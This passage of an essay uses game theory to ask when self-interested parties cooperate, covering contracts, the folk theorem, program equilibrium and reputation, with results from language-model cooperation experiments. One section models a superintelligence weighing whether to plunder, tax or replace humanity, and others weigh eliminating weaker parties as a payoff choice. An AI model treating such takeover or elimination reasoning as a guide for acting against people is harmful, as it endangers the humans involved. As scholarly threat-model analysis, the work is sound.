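Contracts did best at first, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them. Once these models became rarer, mediators did as well as contracts. More information about reputations made the results worse, which suggests that the models had trouble using it.

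A contract can easily make cooperation dominant in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a player who defects alone must pay the other 1.5, cooperating yields 2 when the other player cooperates and 1.5 when they defect, while defecting yields 1.5 and 1. The models' proposals made cooperating at least weakly dominant 81% of the time in this game and 94% of the time in the public goods game. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 83% for Claude and 50% to 67% for the other models.

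Even a good contract does not make cooperation dominant in the whole game, because the players must first accept it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that rejecting every contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. The models still usually accepted the winning proposal. They had no reason to doubt that the payments would happen, since the experiment applied every accepted contract automatically.

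### What the "one-off" label hides

A game with a contract can be one-off in that the players act only once, but someone must have arranged the contract beforehand. A party that can safely eliminate a rival may have no reason to agree to a contract that penalizes doing so. Suppose a government would get 10 from eliminating a disarmed rival and 4 from sparing it. It will not accept a fine on eliminating the rival unless someone compensates it for the 6 it would give up. The rival could offer a tribute of 7, raising the payoff of sparing it to 11. But if the government could eliminate the rival and take the 7 anyway, eliminating would yield 17, so the tribute has to be something that only a living rival can provide, such as its future work.

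The enforcer must also be able to tell what the players did. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that their outsider sees every action, but a government might pass off an elimination as an accident or a famine. If this lowered the chance of a fine to 20%, the fine would have to exceed five times the gain from eliminating.

Most importantly, the enforcer must survive any attack. Salib and Goldstein reject contracts in which humans and AIs agree not to attack each other because the enforcer might not survive. One possible remedy is for each side to leave a deposit of 2.5 with a trustee, who returns it only if that side does not strike. A side that strikes loses its deposit even if it destroys the trustee, provided it cannot seize the money. But destroying the trustee also makes the victim lose its deposit. With the running payoffs, and striking as defection, the result is as follows.

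| | Other holds | Other strikes and destroys the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | −2.5 |
| Strike | 2.5 | −1.5 |

With the deposit, a side does best by holding if it expects the other to hold, but it still does better by striking if it expects a strike, so the game is a stag hunt. Holding is dominant only if someone can still treat the two sides differently after an attack.

The enforcer or trustee also needs a reason to keep its word. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that their outsider has "only one source of power: its reliability". An outsider that would never deal with anyone again could promise to pay and then refuse. If players believe the outsider because it has a business or a reputation to protect, their one-off cooperation depends on the outsider expecting to deal with people again, even though the players expect no future dealings with each other.

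## Repeated games, the folk theorem and permanent elimination

Players who expect to meet again may not need an outside enforcer, because each can punish the other in later rounds. Most explanations of cooperation between self-interested parties rely on this threat. It can support cooperation where defecting is dominant in a single round, but it works only while the injured party is still there to retaliate.

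### The grim trigger

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no last round, and each always sees the other's past moves. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9, getting 3 in every round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. In general, it is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ).

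A player who uses the grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Against such a player, cooperating yields R in every round, while defecting yields T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP ÷ (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the grim trigger is a best reply to itself when δ is at least 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If T were 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. The threat is also credible, because a player who expects the other to defect in every round can do no better than defect too.

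The discount factor can include the chance that the game will end. If a player gives next year's payoffs a weight of 0.95 and the game has an 80% chance of continuing to next year, her δ is 0.76. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains that a constant risk of ending is very different from a known final date. In a known last round, both players defect because nothing can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Mutual defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, however many rounds there are.

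### What the folk theorem adds

Similar threats can support many results besides mutual cooperation, and the folk theorem describes how many. According to Rasmusen, the theorem got its name because its origins are hazy. It uses a player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 1 by defecting too.

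Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, consider any set of average payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each more than her minimax payoff. They show that some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those averages if δ is close enough to 1. In the simplest proof, everyone follows an agreed plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold her to her minimax payoff for ever.

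This punishment may hurt the punishers so much that they would not carry it out. The economist James Friedman avoided this problem by considering only outcomes that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. If anyone departs from the plan, the players play that equilibrium in every later round, as under the grim trigger.

Fudenberg and Maskin found credible punishments for the remaining outcomes. In a two-player game, the players hold each other to their minimax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then resume the plan. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again.

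With three or more players, the punishers may need a reward that the culprit does not share, and some games don't allow this. Suppose three players each choose one of two actions, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them could hold the third to zero by choosing different actions, but they would get zero as well. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that every credible equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player at least a quarter on average, however patient the players are.

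### How this differs from dominance

A player with a dominant action in a one-shot game does not need to be patient. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience determines whether cooperation is possible. Only very impatient players, with δ below 0.2, have a plan that is best whatever the other does, which is to defect in every round. For them, even raising their payoff from 1 to 5 in every later round would not make up for the 1 or more they would lose immediately by cooperating. Above δ = 0.5, no plan is always best, because the best reply to the grim trigger begins by cooperating, while the best reply to someone who always defects begins by defecting.

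A player's choice therefore depends on what she believes about the other player. The table gives the total value of two strategies to the row player at δ = 0.6.

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 |

This is a stag hunt, in which the grim trigger is better only if the other player is at least 50% likely to use it too. At δ = 0.9, a likelihood of about 6% is enough. The required likelihood falls as players become more patient, but it never reaches zero.

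The players must also be able to see what happened. Suppose a victim notices a defection only with probability *d*, and an undetected defector goes back to cooperating. Defecting once gains 2 and risks losing 2 in every later round, so cooperation requires δ to be at least 1 ÷ (1 + *d*). If victims notice half of all defections, the minimum rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If they notice one in ten, it is about 0.91. Fudenberg and Maskin also cite work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in which the result can fail even for two patient players, when they cannot observe each other's actions and chance affects the outcomes. By contrast, a one-shot player with a dominant action does not need to observe anything.

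The other big difference is the number of equilibria. Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every δ. If δ is at least 0.25, the players can also sustain taking turns defecting on each other, so that each gets 5 and 0 alternately. If they are very patient, one can always cooperate while the other defects in three rounds out of five. The constant cooperator then averages 1.2 and the other player 4.2, but she keeps cooperating because defecting would leave her with only 1 per round afterwards. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a credible equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, because practically any behaviour does.

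### When repetition undoes dominance

Repetition can also make matters worse. In the following game, cooperating is strictly dominant.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | −1 |

If the players play once, both cooperate and get 3. Suppose instead that they play forever and expect each other to follow a strange convention, in which they alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. If either player cooperates in a round meant for defecting, they repeat that round until both defect.

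The convention gives each player an average of only 1, yet patient players have reason to follow it. A player who is due to defect expects payoffs that alternate between −1 and 3, starting with −1 now. If she cooperates instead, she gets 0 now and postpones this sequence by a round. That makes her worse off whenever δ is above one third, because the sequence then has a positive value. In the rounds meant for cooperating, defecting would lower her payoff by 1 and change nothing afterwards.

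With two bad rounds for each good one, the average falls to one third. This version works when δ is at least about 0.77, provided any refusal restarts both bad rounds.

Cooperating in every round is still an equilibrium, and a more natural one, but it is no longer the best plan against every opponent. Someone who always cooperated with a follower of the convention would get 0 in the first round meant for defecting, and that round would never end. So cooperating is dominant in each round taken separately, but not in the game as a whole. If the players knew which round was the last, they could reason backwards from it and would cooperate throughout.

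The example adapts one that Fudenberg and Maskin devised for a different purpose. In their game, mutual cooperation yields 1, cooperating with a defector 0, defecting on a cooperator −2 and mutual defection −1. Cooperating is again strictly dominant, and patient players can sustain average payoffs barely above zero. An older method of punishment, in which one player defects while the culprit cooperates, fails in this game. It hurts the punisher more than the culprit, so she must face a longer punishment if she refuses to carry it out, and whoever must then punish her must face a longer one still for refusing. Players give distant rounds too little weight for this escalation to continue. Punishment by mutual defection avoids the problem, but it also makes the bad equilibria possible.

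### Eliminating the punisher

The folk theorem assumes that the same players face the same game in the next round, whatever they did in this one. Permanent elimination breaks this assumption, so the victim can't later defect, withhold trade or refuse to return to the plan.

Suppose a strong party gets 3 a round from sharing a territory with a weak one. It could eliminate the weak party at a one-off loss of 5 and get 4 a round from sole possession. With a discount factor of δ, sharing is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) and eliminating is worth 4 ÷ (1 − δ) − 5. At δ = 0.5, sharing is worth 6 and eliminating 3. The two are equal at δ = 0.8. At δ = 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and eliminating 35. More patience makes elimination more attractive because it gives more weight to the extra 1 in each later round, while the one-off loss stays at 5.

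The power to eliminate also undermines cooperation at lower values of δ. Suppose the strong party could defect on the weak one and get 5 for one round, after which the weak party would retaliate and limit it to 1 per round.

| Plan | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for ever | 6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Eliminate now | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Defect, then accept retaliation | 6 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Defect, then eliminate | 6.5 | 8 | 36.5 |

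At δ = 0.6, the strong party would rather share than eliminate a peaceful neighbour, and retaliation would be enough to deter it from defecting. But it can escape the retaliation by eliminating the neighbour, so it still gains by defecting. With these payoffs, the grim trigger does not protect the weak party at any value of δ.

Making elimination unreliable would restore some protection. Suppose the strong party can attempt it only once, and a failed attempt leaves it with 1 a round for ever. At δ = 0.9, defecting and then attacking is better than sharing only if the attack has more than about a 76% chance of success. Tribute could also help. If the weak party could raise the strong one's payoff from sharing from 3 to just over 3.65 a round, without raising the 5 that a defection yields, sharing would again be better at δ = 0.9. Other parties who survive might also punish the eliminator,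 but that depends on what they learn and whether they care.

### Longer horizons and war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, make a related argument about war. Two sides usually have a short-run reason to settle, since fighting is destructive. But if doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. War can therefore break out even when neither side fears a first strike or misjudges the other's strength.

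An example shows how this can happen between equals. Two countries divide an income of 10 a year equally, and each spends 1 a year on arms while the other remains a threat. Peace is therefore worth 4 a year to each. If they fight, the first year's income falls to 6. Each has an even chance of winning everything, and the winner never has to arm again.

Fighting is worth 3 − 1 = 2 on average in the first year and 5 in each later year. At δ = 0.5, peace is worth 8 and war 7, but at δ = 0.9, peace is worth 40 and war 47. War is better whenever δ is above two thirds, even though each side has a 50% chance of losing everything. The gain comes entirely from no longer having to arm. If the two sides could make an enforceable agreement to disarm, peace would be worth 5 a year and would be better than war at every δ.

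*Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) attributes conflict to two causes, the absence of such agreements and the fact that war changes the sides' future strategic positions in a way that peace does not. The model has no last period, so the result does not come from the unravelling that destroys cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports laboratory results that support the prediction that conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important.

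These models do not contradict the folk theorem. Patience favours cooperation when the loser of a conflict can recover and retaliate, but it can favour fighting when victory is permanent. Expecting a long future together is therefore a poor guide to whether a rival will be peaceful, unless one also knows whether a single victory could end the relationship.

### A superintelligence that lives off human output

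Patience can protect a weaker party if the stronger one depends on what it produces. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this idea to a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight but wants something people make, such as zinc. People can neither punish it nor escape. If it seizes everything, it gets *a* in the first round, but people then produce less, so it gets only *r* in each later round. If it takes a limited share, as a tax, it gets *t* in every round, where *a* > *t* > *r*. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

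δ ≥ (*a* − *t*) ÷ (*a* − *r*).

This is the grim-trigger condition with seizing in place of defecting. With values of 10, 4 and 1, δ must be at least two thirds. People don't have to organise retaliation, because output falls once they have lost the means or the incentive to produce. If rival superintelligences exist and people can move their production to another's territory, the same condition applies for a different reason. The local superintelligence limits what it takes so that people will stay.

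Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system that can be backed up has no natural lifespan. Some researchers recommend training AI systems to care only about the short term, to discourage them from seeking power. On Thompson's view, this training could make a powerful system more predatory.

Much depends on whether the superintelligence could replace people with something better. Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson argues that it might leave some work to people even if it could do that work better itself. But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose the superintelligence could seize the 10, lose 20 by eliminating everyone, and build machines that bring it 5 in each later round.

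| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize everything | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| Tax people | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| Replace people | −5 | 10 | 85 |

Taxing is now best only when δ is between about 0.67 and 0.93. Below that range, the superintelligence does better by plundering people, and above it, by replacing them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people cannot impose sanctions, that they cannot leave, and that the superintelligence is short-sighted. In this example, the worst outcome requires a far-sighted superintelligence. Even where the conclusion holds, it offers limited comfort, since the paper acknowledges that a superintelligence with a stake in human output might enslave people.

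Thompson also considers a superintelligence that expects only one opportunity to take from people. Seizing then dominates taxing, because a larger future output is worth nothing to it. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on until it pays them in advance. Suppose zinc is worth 10 to the superintelligence on delivery, and it could get 6 by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. The superintelligence pays in advance if it gives the delivery a weight of at least 0.6.

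Even then, paying is not dominant. If people took the payment and delivered nothing, the superintelligence could recover only the little they had, which is worth less to it than the 6. It pays because it expects them to deliver, and they deliver because it would otherwise take what they have. The bargain also does not protect people if the superintelligence decides not to pay. They are safe then only because the model assumes that robbing people who own almost nothing is not worth the effort.

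### Programs that read each other

Repetition supports cooperation by letting each player's later actions depend on what the other did earlier. If a player can make her action depend on the other's strategy directly, a single round may be enough. Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this in 2004 with what he called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's and then acts for her.

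In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe the standard example, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both get 3. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and so gets at most 1. Tennenholtz extended this approach to a folk theorem for such games.

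Unlike the twins in the debate over Newcomb's problem, these players can cooperate without any dispute about decision theory, because changing one program causes the other to act differently. But submitting the program is not dominant. If the other player's program does the same thing in slightly different code, both programs defect and each player gets 1, whereas submitting an exact copy of the other program would have earned 3. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing alone.

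Later designs depend less on identical code. In one by Caspar Oesterheld, the program simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain of simulations. A program that always defects against this one gets a payoff of 5 with that small probability and 1 otherwise.

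### Choosing a lawyer

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) generalises the idea to any device that acts for a player and responds to the other player's device. Its example is a divorce with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive in person, or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

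| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperates in person | Aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate in person | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Be aggressive in person | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. Dominance therefore does support cooperation in this one-off dispute, but the result depends on the short list of lawyers. Suppose the spouses could also hire a lawyer who gives way to tough lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. Against that lawyer, hiring a tough lawyer yields 5 and hiring a flexible one yields 1, so hiring a flexible lawyer is no longer dominant. Even with the original list, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, since neither gains by changing alone.

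For any two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of devices whose equilibria cover every outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff. Each player can still act in person instead of using a device. The equilibria include outcomes as lopsided as those of the repeated game.

Conditions can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the action that results, as a lawyer might respond to the kind of lawyer she faces.

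Another difficulty is that players cannot take turns in a single round. In one of their games, two players each get 2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. An average of 5 each is possible only if one of them gives way, and the devices choose which one by a lottery that both sides control. For example, each player could secretly pick heads or tails, with one giving way if the picks match and the other if they differ. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.

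*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends such results to players with private information. It shows that, in some cases, they can reach an efficient outcome if each can make what they reveal depend on the other's commitment, but not if they can simply reveal their information.

### Simulated rounds

Kovarik and colleagues study AI agents that watch a simulation of themselves before they act. If there is only one simulation, agents who have seen it know that they are in the real world and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect. The researchers therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, with a fixed probability *p* that each level contains another below it. An agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, and it cares only about the real outcome.

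Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. An agent about to act has a probability of 1 − *p* of being real. If it is real, it gains 2 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect as well, which lowers the real payoff from 3 to 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

2*p* ≥ 2(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is at least 0.5. This is the grim-trigger threshold with *p* in place of δ. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the match is general. The game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one with a discount factor of *p*, so the folk theorem applies to it.

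The drawbacks of repeated games also carry over. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent can use the same threats to demand unfair terms, such as the right to defect on a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. The researchers expect agents to take part only if they all prefer the result to what would otherwise happen. An agent that could safely eliminate the other and preferred to do so would therefore have no reason to take part.

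### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaces programs with strategies written in ordinary language. Glass imagines an advanced civilisation that meets a weaker one and can study how the weaker one makes decisions. In the game, one player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits an endowment of 60 equally or takes it all. A language model applies the dictator's strategy to decide which. In the tournament, every strategy plays both roles against every other.

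The value of an amount *v* is ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Sharing reduces the dictator's value by 0.68, while receiving a share adds 3.43 to the recipient's. A strategy therefore still gains overall if it shares with five others for each additional one it induces to share with it.

Of nine strategies, the highest scorer shared with exactly those that would share with it, and the one that always took everything scored lowest. Always taking was also weakly dominated, because a strategy that shared only with cooperators who did not subsidise exploiters did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Someone who thinks her opponent might be using any of the nine would therefore never choose always to take.

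This result comes from a tournament, not a folk theorem, and applies only to those nine strategies. Glass points out that no strategy is even weakly dominant when every possible strategy is allowed, since an opponent can always be designed to recognise it and punish it. Weak dominance also does not remove the bad equilibrium in which everyone always takes, because nobody gains by switching alone.

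The outcome can also depend on which strategies are common at the start. In a simulation where high scorers spread rapidly, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with cooperators who exploited the unconditionally generous and drove them out. In the other 20%, strategies that punished such exploitation became common, and the generous survived.

Whatever the other side's strategy contains, taking is worth 0.68 more than sharing to a dictator who has already read it. Sharing is the better choice only because each player's strategy is fixed in advance and can be read by others who may hold the power themselves. A civilisation that knows it is the stronger one and can change its strategy unnoticed gets no such benefit from sparing the weaker one.

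## Reputation and the presence of observers

A party that will never meet its victim again may still have to deal with others who know what it did. Reputation, the other usual explanation of cooperation, depends on what people conclude from someone's past behaviour. It can work within a single relationship, where a player wants her opponent to keep believing she is cooperative. It can also work through third parties, who treat her according to how she treated someone else.

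### A small chance of facing a cooperator

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation unravels from the end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a little doubt about one player can prevent this. Suppose Bob thinks there is a small probability *q* that Alice can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Bob's previous move. Otherwise, she tries to maximize her total payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument has four steps.

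1. If Alice ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not do, Bob knows that she is an ordinary player. The usual unravelling follows, and both defect until the end.
2. Bob can cooperate until Alice first defects, and defect from then on. With *n* rounds left, this earns him 2*n* more than mutual defection if she is a tit-for-tat player, and costs him at most 1 if she is not. He can therefore expect at least 2*qn* − 1 more than mutual defection would give him.
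3. An ordinary Alice who imitates tit-for-tat never ends up more than 5 behind Bob, because she answers each of his defections with one of her own. She too can expect a large gain if many rounds remain.
4. If she defects now, she gets at most 4 more than mutual defection would give her, and nothing extra afterwards. She therefore prefers to imitate tit-for-tat whenever more than 6 ÷ *q* + 2 rounds remain.

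If *q* is 1%, the limit is 602 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds Alice behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 9,398. Bob may still defect occasionally, but Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a ceiling that does not rise with the length of the game. In one of their examples, they expect defection only in the last round, although the ceiling allows for many more rounds of it.

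Cooperation survives even if Bob knows that Alice is an ordinary player, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She keeps pretending that she isn't one, and he acts as if he believes her because he benefits too.

But not every doubt leads to cooperation. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting her, while both know that she has no such preference. Both then defect in every round. If each has this suspicion about the other, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also defect from the start.

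Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the original model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that slight uncertainty about the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible.

Cooperating is still not dominant for Alice, because she defects in the last round whatever Bob believes about her. If she can eliminate Bob, reputation can protect him only if someone else is watching, because all she gains from Bob's own good opinion is his future cooperation.

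### Helping those who help others

Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for helping people who have helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a one-sided donation game. In each encounter, a donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gets *b*. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice.

Suppose first that only the recipient sees what the donor does. Let *V* be the expected value of the donor's later encounters. Giving yields −*c* + δ*V* and keeping yields δ*V*. *V* is the same in both cases, because the recipient will never meet the donor again and nobody else knows what happened. Keeping is therefore better by *c* after any history, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is strictly dominant. Everyone defects in every round, even though the game never ends.

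Zhu and colleagues' proof also relies on the assumption that other players respond only to public information. Without it, a cheated recipient could respond by defecting against her next partner, who could do the same to someone else, until the chain of defections reached the original donor. The assumption is reasonable for large populations. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) find that such chains cannot sustain cooperation once a few people follow fixed habits regardless of their payoffs.

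If everyone sees every action, donors can refuse to help anyone who has ever defected. A donor who gives loses *c* now, gains *b* in her next encounter, and so on. Giving is then worthwhile if δ is at least *c* ÷ *b*, which is 0.2 when *c* is 1 and *b* is 5. The same condition is enough when only the recipient sees the action, provided she reports it truthfully to everyone. If she will never meet the donor again, she gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and it is the only credible one if the players know which round is the last.

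Zhu and colleagues then had language models play the game in groups of nine, with the same *b* and *c* and a δ of 0.99. They told each model to care only about its own long-run payoff. In the open-ended games, they told the models that play would continue indefinitely but stopped it after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
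|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Six of the eight models never gave when nobody else would hear about it. The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, gave often when gossip could reward them and hardly ever when the game had a known end. GPT-4o Mini gave almost as often when the end was known as when gossip could reward it, so its giving is poor evidence that reputation influenced it. The results for Kimi and Qwen varied so much between runs that the gap between them means little.

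Gossip also remained useful despite some abuse. Zhu and colleagues added two agents who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two. Written messages worked better than ratings of 1 or 0, and agents cooperated much less when the ratings had no agreed meaning. In CoopEval, by contrast, giving models more of their partners' history lowered their payoffs.

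### What observers need to see

Heller and Mohlin ask whether strangers can sustain cooperation by looking at a few of each other's past actions. In their model, people from a very large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before playing, each person sees a random sample of her partner's past actions toward others. A small share of the population follows fixed strategies.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Heller and Mohlin prove that whenever the first gain is larger, the only stable outcome is for ordinary players always to defect, however many past actions they see. Someone with a clean record is more likely to cooperate, and this makes her a more profitable person to cheat. A bad record therefore brings better treatment than a good one. (The proof considers only strategies that depend on what a player sees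 of her current partner. Without that restriction, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation.)

If S is lowered from 0 to −2, defecting on a defector gains 3, more than the 2 gained by defecting on a cooperator, and cooperation can be stable if people see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if the sample contains no defections and defect if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, some cooperate and some defect. This theorem does not cover the two-sided donation game, which lies on the border between the two cases because defecting gains *c* against either kind of partner.

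The kind of information observers have matters as well as the amount. With the usual payoffs, cooperation still fails if observers see what both sides did in each past encounter. It can succeed in every prisoner's dilemma if they see only how a person treated cooperators, because she can then defect on a defector without damaging her record.

### Reputation as a payoff

The simplest way to include reputation in a one-off decision is to subtract a fixed penalty *r* from the payoff of defecting. Cooperating is then strictly dominant if *r* exceeds both T − R and P − S. With the usual payoffs, *r* must be greater than 2.

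A much smaller *r* can be enough in a preservation choice if upkeep is low and the loss of standing is certain. In the earlier example, eliminating a useless party was better by only the upkeep of 0.001, so a loss of standing worth 0.002 in every state would make preserving strictly dominant.

The difficulty is that *r* is rarely the same in every state. The next table shows how different reactions change the usual prisoner's dilemma.

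| Observers' reaction | *r* for defecting on a cooperator | *r* for defecting on a defector | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn all defection | 3 | 3 | Cooperating is dominant |
| Excuse retaliation | 3 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| See nothing | 0 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Admire ruthlessness | −1 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The second row is especially awkward because most people would excuse someone for defecting on a defector, and Heller and Mohlin's best arrangement depends on observers doing so. This leniency removes the penalty for defecting when the other side defects, so the rule that best supports cooperation in a population cannot make cooperation dominant in a single encounter.

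A defector might also go unseen. If she would lose 4 in standing when seen, and the chance of being seen is 60%, her average loss is 2.4. That is enough to make cooperating better on average, whichever action the other player takes, but defecting is still better in every state where nobody is watching. Elimination further weakens the incentive to cooperate, because it can remove the witness. In the gossip game, only the recipient can report the donor, so if the donor could silence her permanently, keeping would again be dominant.

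*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes similar problems on trading websites. A seller with a bad rating can leave and return under a new name, so the rating can never hurt her more than starting again would. Websites can make starting again less attractive by letting established traders give newcomers worse terms. Buyers may also hesitate to report a bad seller who can rate them in return. Wolitzky cites strong evidence that eBay sellers retaliated in this way in 2006 and 2007, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from doing so.

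### Is the decision still one-off?

If *r* represents business that a defector will lose, she expects her choice to affect later dealings, so the game is one-shot only with respect to her present partner. Wolitzky makes the same point about models of indirect reciprocity, which he calls "essentially repeated games".

The donation game shows what the single number *r* conceals. If everyone else refuses to help known defectors, a donor who defects loses all the later rounds of giving and receiving, which are worth

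*r* = (δ*b* − δ²*c*) ÷ (1 − δ²).

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.99, *r* is about 199, more than the 1 she saves by defecting. At δ = 0.1, *r* is about 0.5, so she defects. If everyone else always defects, *r* is zero at any δ, because a good reputation earns her nothing. Writing *r* into the payoff table as a fixed payoff makes cooperation look dominant by assuming how everyone else will behave.

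The decision really is one-off in one case, when someone dislikes being thought cruel even by people she will never meet. Their opinion is then part of the result she cares about, so *r* is a preference, like concern for the victim, and doesn't depend on later dealings. It still has to be large enough in every state, including those in which nobody finds out.

### Mistaking a repeated encounter for a single one

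People often cooperate with strangers in experiments where nobody can identify them. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, explain this without appealing to observers. Our ancestors could rarely be sure that they would never see someone again. Defecting against someone they would meet again could lose them a long and beneficial relationship, whereas cooperating with someone they would never meet again meant only a small, one-time loss.

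Suppose a partner plays tit-for-tat, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. In a single encounter, cooperating yields 2 and defecting 3. In a relationship of ten rounds on average, cooperating yields 20, while defecting throughout yields 3. If the encounter has a 16% chance of being repeated, cooperating is better on average by 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1 = 1.88. Cooperating is not dominant, because it yields 1 less than defecting against a partner who always defects, in either kind of encounter.

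Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Agents met in pairs, and each saw an unreliable cue about whether the encounter would be repeated. They could play tit-for-tat or always defect, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. Across the simulations, the benefit *b* ranged from 1.5 to 10 times the cost, the average length of repeated encounters from 2 to 100 rounds, and the share of one-shot encounters from 10% to 90%.

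In the first set of simulations, agents judged the probabilities correctly, and evolution determined how often they cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot. This rate started near zero. The results below are for simulations with *b* at 3 and half of all encounters one-shot.

| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average rounds if repeated | Cooperation despite the belief |
|---|---|---|
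| 16% | 5 | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 47% |

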